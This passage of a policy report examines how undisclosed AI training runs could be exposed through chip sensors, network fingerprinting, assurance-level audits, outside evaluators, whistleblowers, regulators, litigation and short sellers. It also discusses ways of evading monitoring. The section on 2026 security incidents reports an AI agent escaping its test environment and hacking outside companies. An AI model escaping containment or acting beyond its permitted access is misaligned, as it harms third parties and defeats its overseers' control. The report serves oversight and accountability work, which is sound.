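| Layer | How it could reveal undeclared work | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip logs its own activity | Some features are common, but securing them against a hostile government is unsolved |
| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Suitable taps and methods of analysis still needed |
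| Physical sensors | Power use and other measurements show how much work the chips did | Tamper-proof equipment and reliable estimates of expected use still needed |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready to set up, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Precedents exist, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information by their own means | Already exists, but others cannot easily check the findings |

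The three technical layers could give precise evidence but could probably be evaded until further research improves them. The other three need much less preparation but depend on what people know and are willing to say. Baker and colleagues based their analysis on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, not on trials of the complete system.

Plans for verifying international AI agreements include physical inspection more often than new hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such plans, including Baker's. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include verification mechanisms on the chips, and four include cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. Researchers' agreement on inspection does not show that inspectors would succeed.

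### Experiments with sensors and network records

Kimpson (2026) has since tested the sensor layer experimentally. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, he clamped a current sensor around a power supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He fitted a statistical model only to permitted work (idling and running a finished AI model), and the monitor flagged any pattern that looked different from that work.

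The sensor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches in which the chip was training a model, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, typically within three seconds. The training included fine-tuning, so in principle a sensor like this could detect a run that is not visible in the monthly totals.

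False alarms could become a problem in a real data centre. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably. If that rate held, monitoring 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. An auditor could look for alarms on many chips at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip and a very small AI model. The method also needs complete and honest recordings of permitted work, and Kimpson did not test it against an operator who adjusted the disguise to fool the monitor.

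The experiment treated all training as forbidden, but an AI developer trains models every day. At such a company, an alarm would show only that a certain chip was training at a certain time, and the auditor would have to search the run register for a job that explained the alarm. The sensor could not show what subject the run had taught the model, such as biology or French.

A meter for a whole building is easier to install than a sensor on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm even when its speed changes. When the operator did not try to hide the run, the software detected at least 96 percent of large runs, with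 false alarms in 1 percent of cases. Against the most effective disguise tested, it detected at least 87 percent of runs over a day.

These results came from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. In their simulation, the software looked for one dominant run against a background that included fine-tuning runs.

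Network records would give more detail about the work itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to hash and time-stamp all data entering and leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounted for the recorded traffic. In Cankaya's similar design, the developer would keep the full data, and the auditor would hold only the hashes and pick random samples to examine in a secure facility. This would protect trade secrets while preventing the developer from rewriting the data afterwards.

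Cankaya points out that a mismatch may not prove cheating, because a hardware fault or a software error could also cause one. The two sides would need to agree on how to investigate a mismatch. His paper is a working draft describing a system that nobody has built, and he asks experts to find mistakes in the draft.

Sensors and network taps work only where somebody has installed them. The fingerprinting proposal does not cover undeclared hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects inspectors to know about large groups of chips but warns that a violator could have small, secret data centres.

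### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combined several of these methods in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes all the access given at the levels below it. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates are what they expected as of January 2026.

| Level | Access | Methods | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, written statements about its training | Tests for dangerous abilities, document review, some interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
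| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power | Repeating some of the company's tests, interviews across departments, checking that the audited model is the one in use | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | All models and training data, detailed logs, compute accounting, relevant internal messages | Continuous monitoring over several years, automatic detection of undisclosed training | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
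| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure, full access for several independent teams | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper states that neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 can detect an undisclosed training run. This is more surprising at AAL-2, since the audit takes months and includes records of computing power. But the auditors see only samples of the training logs, and they assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

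AAL-2 could still help with two of the four omissions. Auditors who repeat the company's tests and interview its staff might discover a skipped step. If they check that the deployed model matches the one they audited, they might also notice fine-tuning done after the audit. They would see that the model had changed but might not find the run that changed it.

At AAL-3, auditors could detect major undisclosed runs if the compute accounting is good enough. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion in which auditors rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size. For the removal record, the agreed size would matter as much as the quality of the accounting, since the fine-tuning run in the earlier example used only 768 chip-hours. AAL-4 is meant to reveal even relatively small hidden runs, and its sample conclusion covers fine-tuning for dangerous abilities.

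An AAL-3 audit could still fail if someone compromised the monitoring equipment or if several parties conspired. AAL-4 uses multiple teams and tests of the monitoring itself to reduce this risk, but Brundage and colleagues do not claim it could rule out completely new methods of evasion.

### Audits carried out by December 2026

A search found no audit labelled AAL-2 or higher up to December 2026. Several outside assessments had taken place, however, and some gave the assessors more access than AAL-1 requires.

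In 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks. According to the review, Anthropic provided the non-public evidence through existing documents, written answers and interviews with staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. All four companies took part in the assessment.

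The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, tried a more secure way to test a model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's August trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model's weights and AVERI's questions entered a protected computing environment in encrypted form, and only AVERI could read and grade the results. This method could prevent a developer from preparing for the questions, but it does not show how the developer trained the model.

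In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to that of its own employees, including office space, company computers and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the researchers could not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

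Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already had a business partnership. At AAL-3, by contrast, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Thezvi welcomed the agreements but objected that the projects are short, that assessors can talk only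 to certain staff, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

These arrangements could provide some of the access an AAL-2 audit needs. But studying one selected run does not test whether the list of runs is complete. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no 2026 title that indicates an audit of a developer's run register. METR's researchers at Anthropic might come across an unlisted run while talking to staff or using internal tools, much as WorldCom's internal auditors found false entries during a review of spending.

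### What testing the model can show

Outsiders can also test the finished model, as engineers tested Volkswagen's cars by driving them on the road. Suppose a developer claims in its records that a model has lost its knowledge of a dangerous subject, and testers give the model 200 questions with four possible answers each. A model that only guesses would get about 50 right and would rarely score far above 60. If the model gets 80 right, the developer's claim is probably false.

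The score would not identify a missing run. The cause could be a failed removal, later fine-tuning or a skipped step. The model could also have worked out some answers from general science that the developer never meant to remove. If the tested product can search the internet, it may have looked up the answers.

Older checkpoints can narrow down these explanations. If the checkpoint saved immediately after the removal scores 51 and the released model scores 80 under the same conditions, something probably changed between them, and the auditor can search the scheduler logs for that period. If both score 80, later training is a less likely cause, and the auditor should look first at the removal. This comparison needs genuine checkpoints with reliable dates, and a developer that had hidden a run might not provide them.

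A low score is weaker evidence, because a model may have knowledge that a few weeks of questions did not reveal. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AAL-1 audit can miss abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out. Testers may not have the time or access to use such methods. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators of dangerous abilities often have little time and limited information and access to the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

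## 2024–2026: Who could expose an undisclosed training run

Sensors and tamper-evident logs might one day reveal an undisclosed training run automatically. Until developers install them, such a run is more likely to be exposed by someone who notices something odd and tells a person who can act. Whether that happens depends on what people can see, what they gain or lose by speaking, and which records the law lets them obtain. The AI episodes below involve warnings, leaks, security incidents and undisclosed training data, but none is a confirmed case of a run hidden from an auditor.

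### What employees know and what they risk

Employees start the runs, read the results and discuss them with colleagues, so they are the most likely to know about an undisclosed one. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

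One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to promise never to disparage OpenAI after leaving. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The law had given him little protection, because ordinary whistleblower laws cover people who report illegal conduct, and the dangers the signatories feared were not illegal.

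The same gap could affect someone who reports a missing run. A developer that voluntarily publishes a removal record but leaves out a fine-tuning run may not have broken any law. An employee who reports the omission is safer where a law requires the record or prohibits misleading statements about it.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of giving an outside researcher information about its model designs. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages. OpenAI said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Either way, their colleagues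 now know that informal contact with an outside expert can get them fired. Someone reporting an undisclosed training run would probably have to describe technical details that the company considers secret.

Some insiders speak anyway. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and publicly criticised the industry's safety culture, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. In November 2026, Axios reported on disputes over unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews, according to Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*. That month, Google DeepMind researchers asked for freedom to discuss AI's risks publicly despite their confidentiality agreements, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly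 discuss AI risks*.

These complaints were about safety in general, not undisclosed training runs. But the Axios interviews suggest that journalists do learn about unreleased models, and a large hidden run would produce one.

### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The largest of these developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

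SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee could argue that a published record of removing dangerous knowledge from a model broke the law by leaving out a training run that restored it. But the act's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who fine-tuned the model for customers might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect reports to journalists or outside researchers.

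The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have explicitly protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. An employee in California could also use the channel, but might find it hard to enforce those rules against an American employer.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, a proposed US federal law, in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower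 Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If passed, it might protect someone who reported that fine-tuning had restored a model's dangerous knowledge. Protection would be less certain for someone who reported a discarded attempt to remove that knowledge, because the discarded model might not endanger anyone.

None of these measures offers a reward. Under a separate 2010 US law, the SEC can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. To qualify, an employee would need evidence that the omission violated securities law, for instance because the developer had given investors false assurances about its models. The False Claims Act might apply if a developer used a false removal record to sell a model to the federal government.

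Owning shares may discourage employees from reporting omissions. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and most existing holders cannot sell for up to 180 days. Ordinary employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An employee who exposed a serious omission while she was barred from selling could reduce the value of her own savings.

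### How likely it is that somebody reports a run

Suppose each person who knows about an undisclosed run has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is:

*1 − 0.95ⁿ*

The chance of exposure is about 14 percent if three people know about the run, 40 percent if ten do, and more than 99 percent if 100 do. On these assumptions, a developer could hardly hide an initial training run that involved 100 people, but a fine-tuning run known to three would usually stay secret.

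In practice, colleagues do not decide independently. They have the same managers, similar contracts and often the same opinion about whether an omission matters. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the whole team considers the omission justified and nobody reports it. Otherwise, each person has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 100 reports the run is only about 50 percent, and adding another thousand people would barely change it.

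People may also stay silent because they expect somebody else to speak. A well-publicised dismissal can make everyone more cautious at once. Baker and colleagues add that a whistleblower programme's success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

Perhaps far fewer than 100 people would recognise the omission, since they would have to know both that the run took place and that the record leaves it out. The engineers who start a run may never read the removal record, and the people who write the record may depend on the engineers for the list of runs. Developers also restrict internal information to prevent theft, which makes it harder for employees to notice that a run is missing from the record.

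Employees who know about an undisclosed run may agree with leaving it out. Five failed removal attempts can look like ordinary research to the people who made them. Employees also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some researchers in Wright's account believe people will always be able to control AI models, while others want all new training to stop. A researcher with the first view may sincerely think a missing run is just a paperwork problem.

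Automated research could reduce the number of witnesses further. If AI agents choose the data, start the runs and write the reports, perhaps only one supervisor, or nobody, would know about a particular run. The agents' messages and logs would still be evidence, but somebody would have to read them.

### How internal auditors could help

WorldCom's internal auditors found false entries because they could open the company's ledger. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar team that would report directly to the board and, in principle, have unrestricted access to internal information.

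The proposal describes audits at three levels. For a removal record, they could work as follows:

- A model-level audit tests the model's abilities and the quality of the developer's own tests. It could show that dangerous knowledge is still present.
- A system-level audit examines logging, monitoring and access controls. It could check whether every job in the scheduler reaches the run register.
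- A governance-level audit examines who approves a release and what they know when they do. It could establish whether the board heard about failed attempts.

Gomez and colleagues warn that governance audits can overlook how a company's technical systems are actually run. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it did not fix known software vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited in 2017. Similarly, an AI developer could have a strict rule requiring engineers to register training runs, and the engineers could ignore it.

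Another difficulty is that companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days. Three releases could pass between audits. They suggest more frequent audits after serious incidents, and focused reviews of six to eight weeks when an unexpected problem arises. They also discuss continuous auditing, in which software checks for problems as they occur. This would be the best way to find a fine-tuning run that lasts only a few hours, because the software could compare each new scheduler entry with the run register.

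A developer could be audited by its own employees, an outside firm or both. Employees can work inside its secure systems, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. Staff who move from a safety team might audit controls they helped to design. An outside firm may look more independent, but it needs access to sensitive information and may hope to sell the developer other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists.

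Their paper describes a possible system that they had not tested. They found little evidence that existing checks covered developers' overall controls or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. An internal auditor can also take a concern to the board without the public hearing about it. If the directors wanted to keep the run secret, the auditor would face the same choice as any other employee.

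### What outside evaluators can see

Outside audits in the United States still depend largely on voluntary promises. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require the largest developers to have outside firms audit them twice a year and to report critical incidents. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years.

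California, Illinois and New York have passed laws on advanced AI. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that a draft federal bill Anthropic had privately circulated would bar states from requiring independent evaluations, published safety plans or incident reports. Such a ban could remove states' power to order audits while auditors still lack good ways to find an undisclosed training run.

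In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Later that month, both companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic has since created three levels of access, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

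| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by SecureBio | Information for a narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact some details |
| Third, used by METR | Systems similar to those its risk assessment teams use | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The chapter's subject is close to that of a removal record, but SecureBio has the lowest level of access. A reviewer who sees only the finished chapter and selected evidence has little chance of finding a training run that the chapter leaves out. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

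METR has a better chance of exposing an undisclosed training run, especially if the risk assessment teams can see the scheduler logs. A log can show that a run took place without describing the model's internal design, which METR isn't allowed to see. But Anthropic might need to redact parts of the log that both record a run and describe the design.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, partly because information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine such information and publish their evidence and conclusions. The public might therefore learn that METR had checked a list of training runs, but not see the list itself. That would still be useful if METR could say how it had tested whether the list was complete and what it had been unable to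 examine.

METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to be open about limits on access. Private interviews matter because an employee may not mention an unlisted run in front of a manager. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company, but it still chooses the evaluators itself, as does OpenAI.

OpenAI has also tried placing researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit organisation, inside the company. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. OpenAI presented its later agreements with four assessors as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz called this plausible on his blog, thezvi, but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise to provide employee-like access.

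### What regulators can demand

Regulators can compel a developer to provide information that evaluators have to negotiate for. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Developers must keep technical documentation of the training process and the computing power they used.

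The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. Leaving a training run out of the reply could therefore be an offence even if the run broke no other rule.

These powers do not solve the completeness problem, because the reply still comes from the developer, just as the SEC's copy of the clearing agency's records came from Madoff. A tip to the AI Office would help the Commission more if it named a date or a group of chips, because officials could then demand the logs for that period and question the people who were working then.

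An official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can demand documents and testimony about deceptive business practices. A developer's false public claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model might count as deceptive, but in an industry-wide inquiry the FTC may never examine the records of a particular removal.

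Congress may also investigate. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, and incoming committee leaders have promised to examine AI companies. Committees can subpoena documents and testimony, but they also have many other subjects to cover, including chip exports and data centres.

Regulators can sometimes act without proving that anyone hid anything. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend public access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Anthropic's draft bill would set a much higher standard for an order to stop training. According to Wiblin, the government would have to convince a federal court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would expire after 45 days unless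 the government proved its case again. A regulator that only suspected an undisclosed run would struggle to meet this standard.

### How lawsuits exposed undisclosed training data

Lawsuits have already revealed facts about training that AI developers had not published. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other, a process called discovery.

In July 2023 Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta over Llama, its family of language models. They had a public starting point because Meta's paper about the first Llama model had named Books3, a collection containing pirated books. Through discovery, they obtained internal messages about using books from Library Genesis (LibGen), an online pirate library, and about not disclosing this publicly. Filings quoting these messages became public in early 2025. In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta on the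 main copyright question, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and his decision did not depend on whether Meta had disclosed its data.

In 2024 Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic. The evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, most of them from LibGen and another pirate library. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books could be lawful, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

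Both cases were about training data, not undisclosed training runs. But the authors who sued obtained dataset records and staff messages, and similar documents could reveal a discarded removal attempt or a decision to skip a test. Staff would probably have written such messages before anyone expected a lawsuit, so they may be more candid than a report prepared for an auditor.

However, discovery is slow. The most revealing messages in the case against Meta were published about a year and a half after the case began. Companies may also delete data before anyone sues. In another case brought by authors, OpenAI said that in 2022, before the lawsuit, it had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3.

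A person also needs a legal claim before a court will order discovery. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If the case goes ahead, the coalition could ask how the developers removed dangerous knowledge from their models and what they tried first. But the court could dismiss the claim before discovery, or keep sensitive documents from the public.

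Anthropic's shareholders can now also sue if false statements cause them losses. But the share price probably wouldn't fall until the omission had come out some other way, so shareholders are more likely to obtain proof than to raise the first suspicion.

### What the 2026 security incidents revealed

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, disclosed that an intruder it had not yet identified had broken into its systems. Five days later, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI announced that one of its own agents was responsible, having escaped from a test environment. The agent had used two OpenAI models, one an advanced internal prototype. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, and Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of another company, Modal.

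Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. It said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

These were undisclosed security incidents, not falsified records or hidden training runs. Hugging Face could discover the intrusion without OpenAI's help because the agent left traces on Hugging Face's computers. A training run leaves traces mostly on the developer's equipment, so there is usually no victim with separate logs.

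The closest equivalent would be a customer who gets dangerous instructions from a model that was supposed to have had that knowledge removed. But many customers would never ask for such instructions, and someone who planned to cause harm with them would have no reason to report the model.

Journalists can connect such an observation with evidence from inside the company. They cannot compel anyone to hand over documents, and they depend heavily on the insiders discussed above, but they can still force a company to respond. Wiblin argues that AI companies fear public criticism partly because it makes talented staff harder to recruit and keep. Press coverage made OpenAI back down over Kokotajlo's shares. An undisclosed fine-tuning run would be harder to report, since few sources would know about it and readers would need to be told why it mattered.

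### What a short seller could measure

Until recently, nobody could bet directly against Anthropic's shares, just as nobody could against Theranos's. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private. In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" to list and said a listing in 2027 was likely, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrowed this to the first half of the year.

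Shares can be hard to short even after a company lists. The investor Dan Niles tried to borrow Anthropic shares soon after trading began and found none available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's 20X Sales Valuation Makes Samsung And Hynix Look Like Bargains*. *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* reported that short positions have since increased, but this may mean only that investors think the shares are too expensive.

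According to its listing documents, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. These figures could help a short seller judge whether Anthropic can pay its bills, but a single training run would be far too small to show up in them. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the 710,000 chip-hours needed for Google's PaLM would cost about $2.1 million, or 0.003 percent of the payments due within 12 months. The fine-tuning run of 768 chip-hours would cost about $2,300.

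A short seller might learn more from physical evidence. If a developer told investors it had postponed a large training run, the short seller could look for signs that the developer's data centre was using unusually large amounts of power, although customers using finished models might also explain the high usage. The short seller could also hire experts to test a model whose developer claimed to have removed dangerous knowledge. This would resemble the customer counts at Luckin Coffee's shops, except that publishing detailed results could spread the dangerous knowledge.

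The profit from such work is uncertain, because a false removal record might hardly affect the share price unless customers left or regulators intervened. Anthropic's founders also control 50.1 percent of the votes, according to The Tech Portal, so ordinary shareholders could not outvote them if they refused to investigate.

### Which channels could reveal which omissions

The ratings in the table estimate how likely each channel is to raise a specific suspicion under present arrangements. They are inferences from the evidence above, not measured probabilities. The rating for internal auditors applies only if the developer has set up such a team with access to scheduler logs and stored files.

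| Channel | Large initial run | Discarded removal attempt | Skipped step | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Good: many people know | Fair: the team knows but may consider failures normal | Fair: those who know may be responsible | Poor: few people know, and they may not read the record |
| Internal auditors | Good: weeks of scheduler entries | Fair: an entry exists but may look like routine research | Good: they can compare the plan with the files | Good: they can compare the tested and released weights |
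| Outside evaluators | Fair: staff may mention it | Poor: they usually study selected projects | Fair: interviews may reveal it | Fair: they may notice changed weights if they receive both versions |
| Regulators | Fair: they can demand computing records | Poor: they need a tip | Poor: they need a tip | Poor: the run is too small to stand out in totals |
| Litigants | Fair: many records, but a long wait | Fair: messages may compare attempts | Fair: messages may mention deadlines | Fair: messages may discuss the new version |
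| Journalists | Fair: many possible sources | Poor: few sources and a technical story | Poor: few sources | Poor: few sources |
| Customers and outside testers | Poor: they cannot test an unreleased model | Poor: nobody outside uses the discarded model | Fair: dangerous knowledge may remain | Fair: dangerous knowledge may return |
| Short sellers | Poor: hard to separate from other computing | Poor: no visible effect on the business | Poor: only product tests might help | Poor: only product tests might help |

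Litigants get a fair rating throughout because messages can survive for years, but this assumes they have a valid claim and the court allows discovery. They are also likely to be too late to stop a release. Internal auditors could act much sooner, but their high ratings depend on the board supporting them, as WorldCom's audit committee did.

Almost everyone would have difficulty finding discarded attempts, because they leave no trace in the released model and the people who made them may honestly believe they don't belong in the record. A rule requiring companies to record every attempt would help even without new inspection powers. An employee who saw that five failed attempts were missing from the record would then know that the company had broken a rule, and would have a better claim to legal protection when reporting it.
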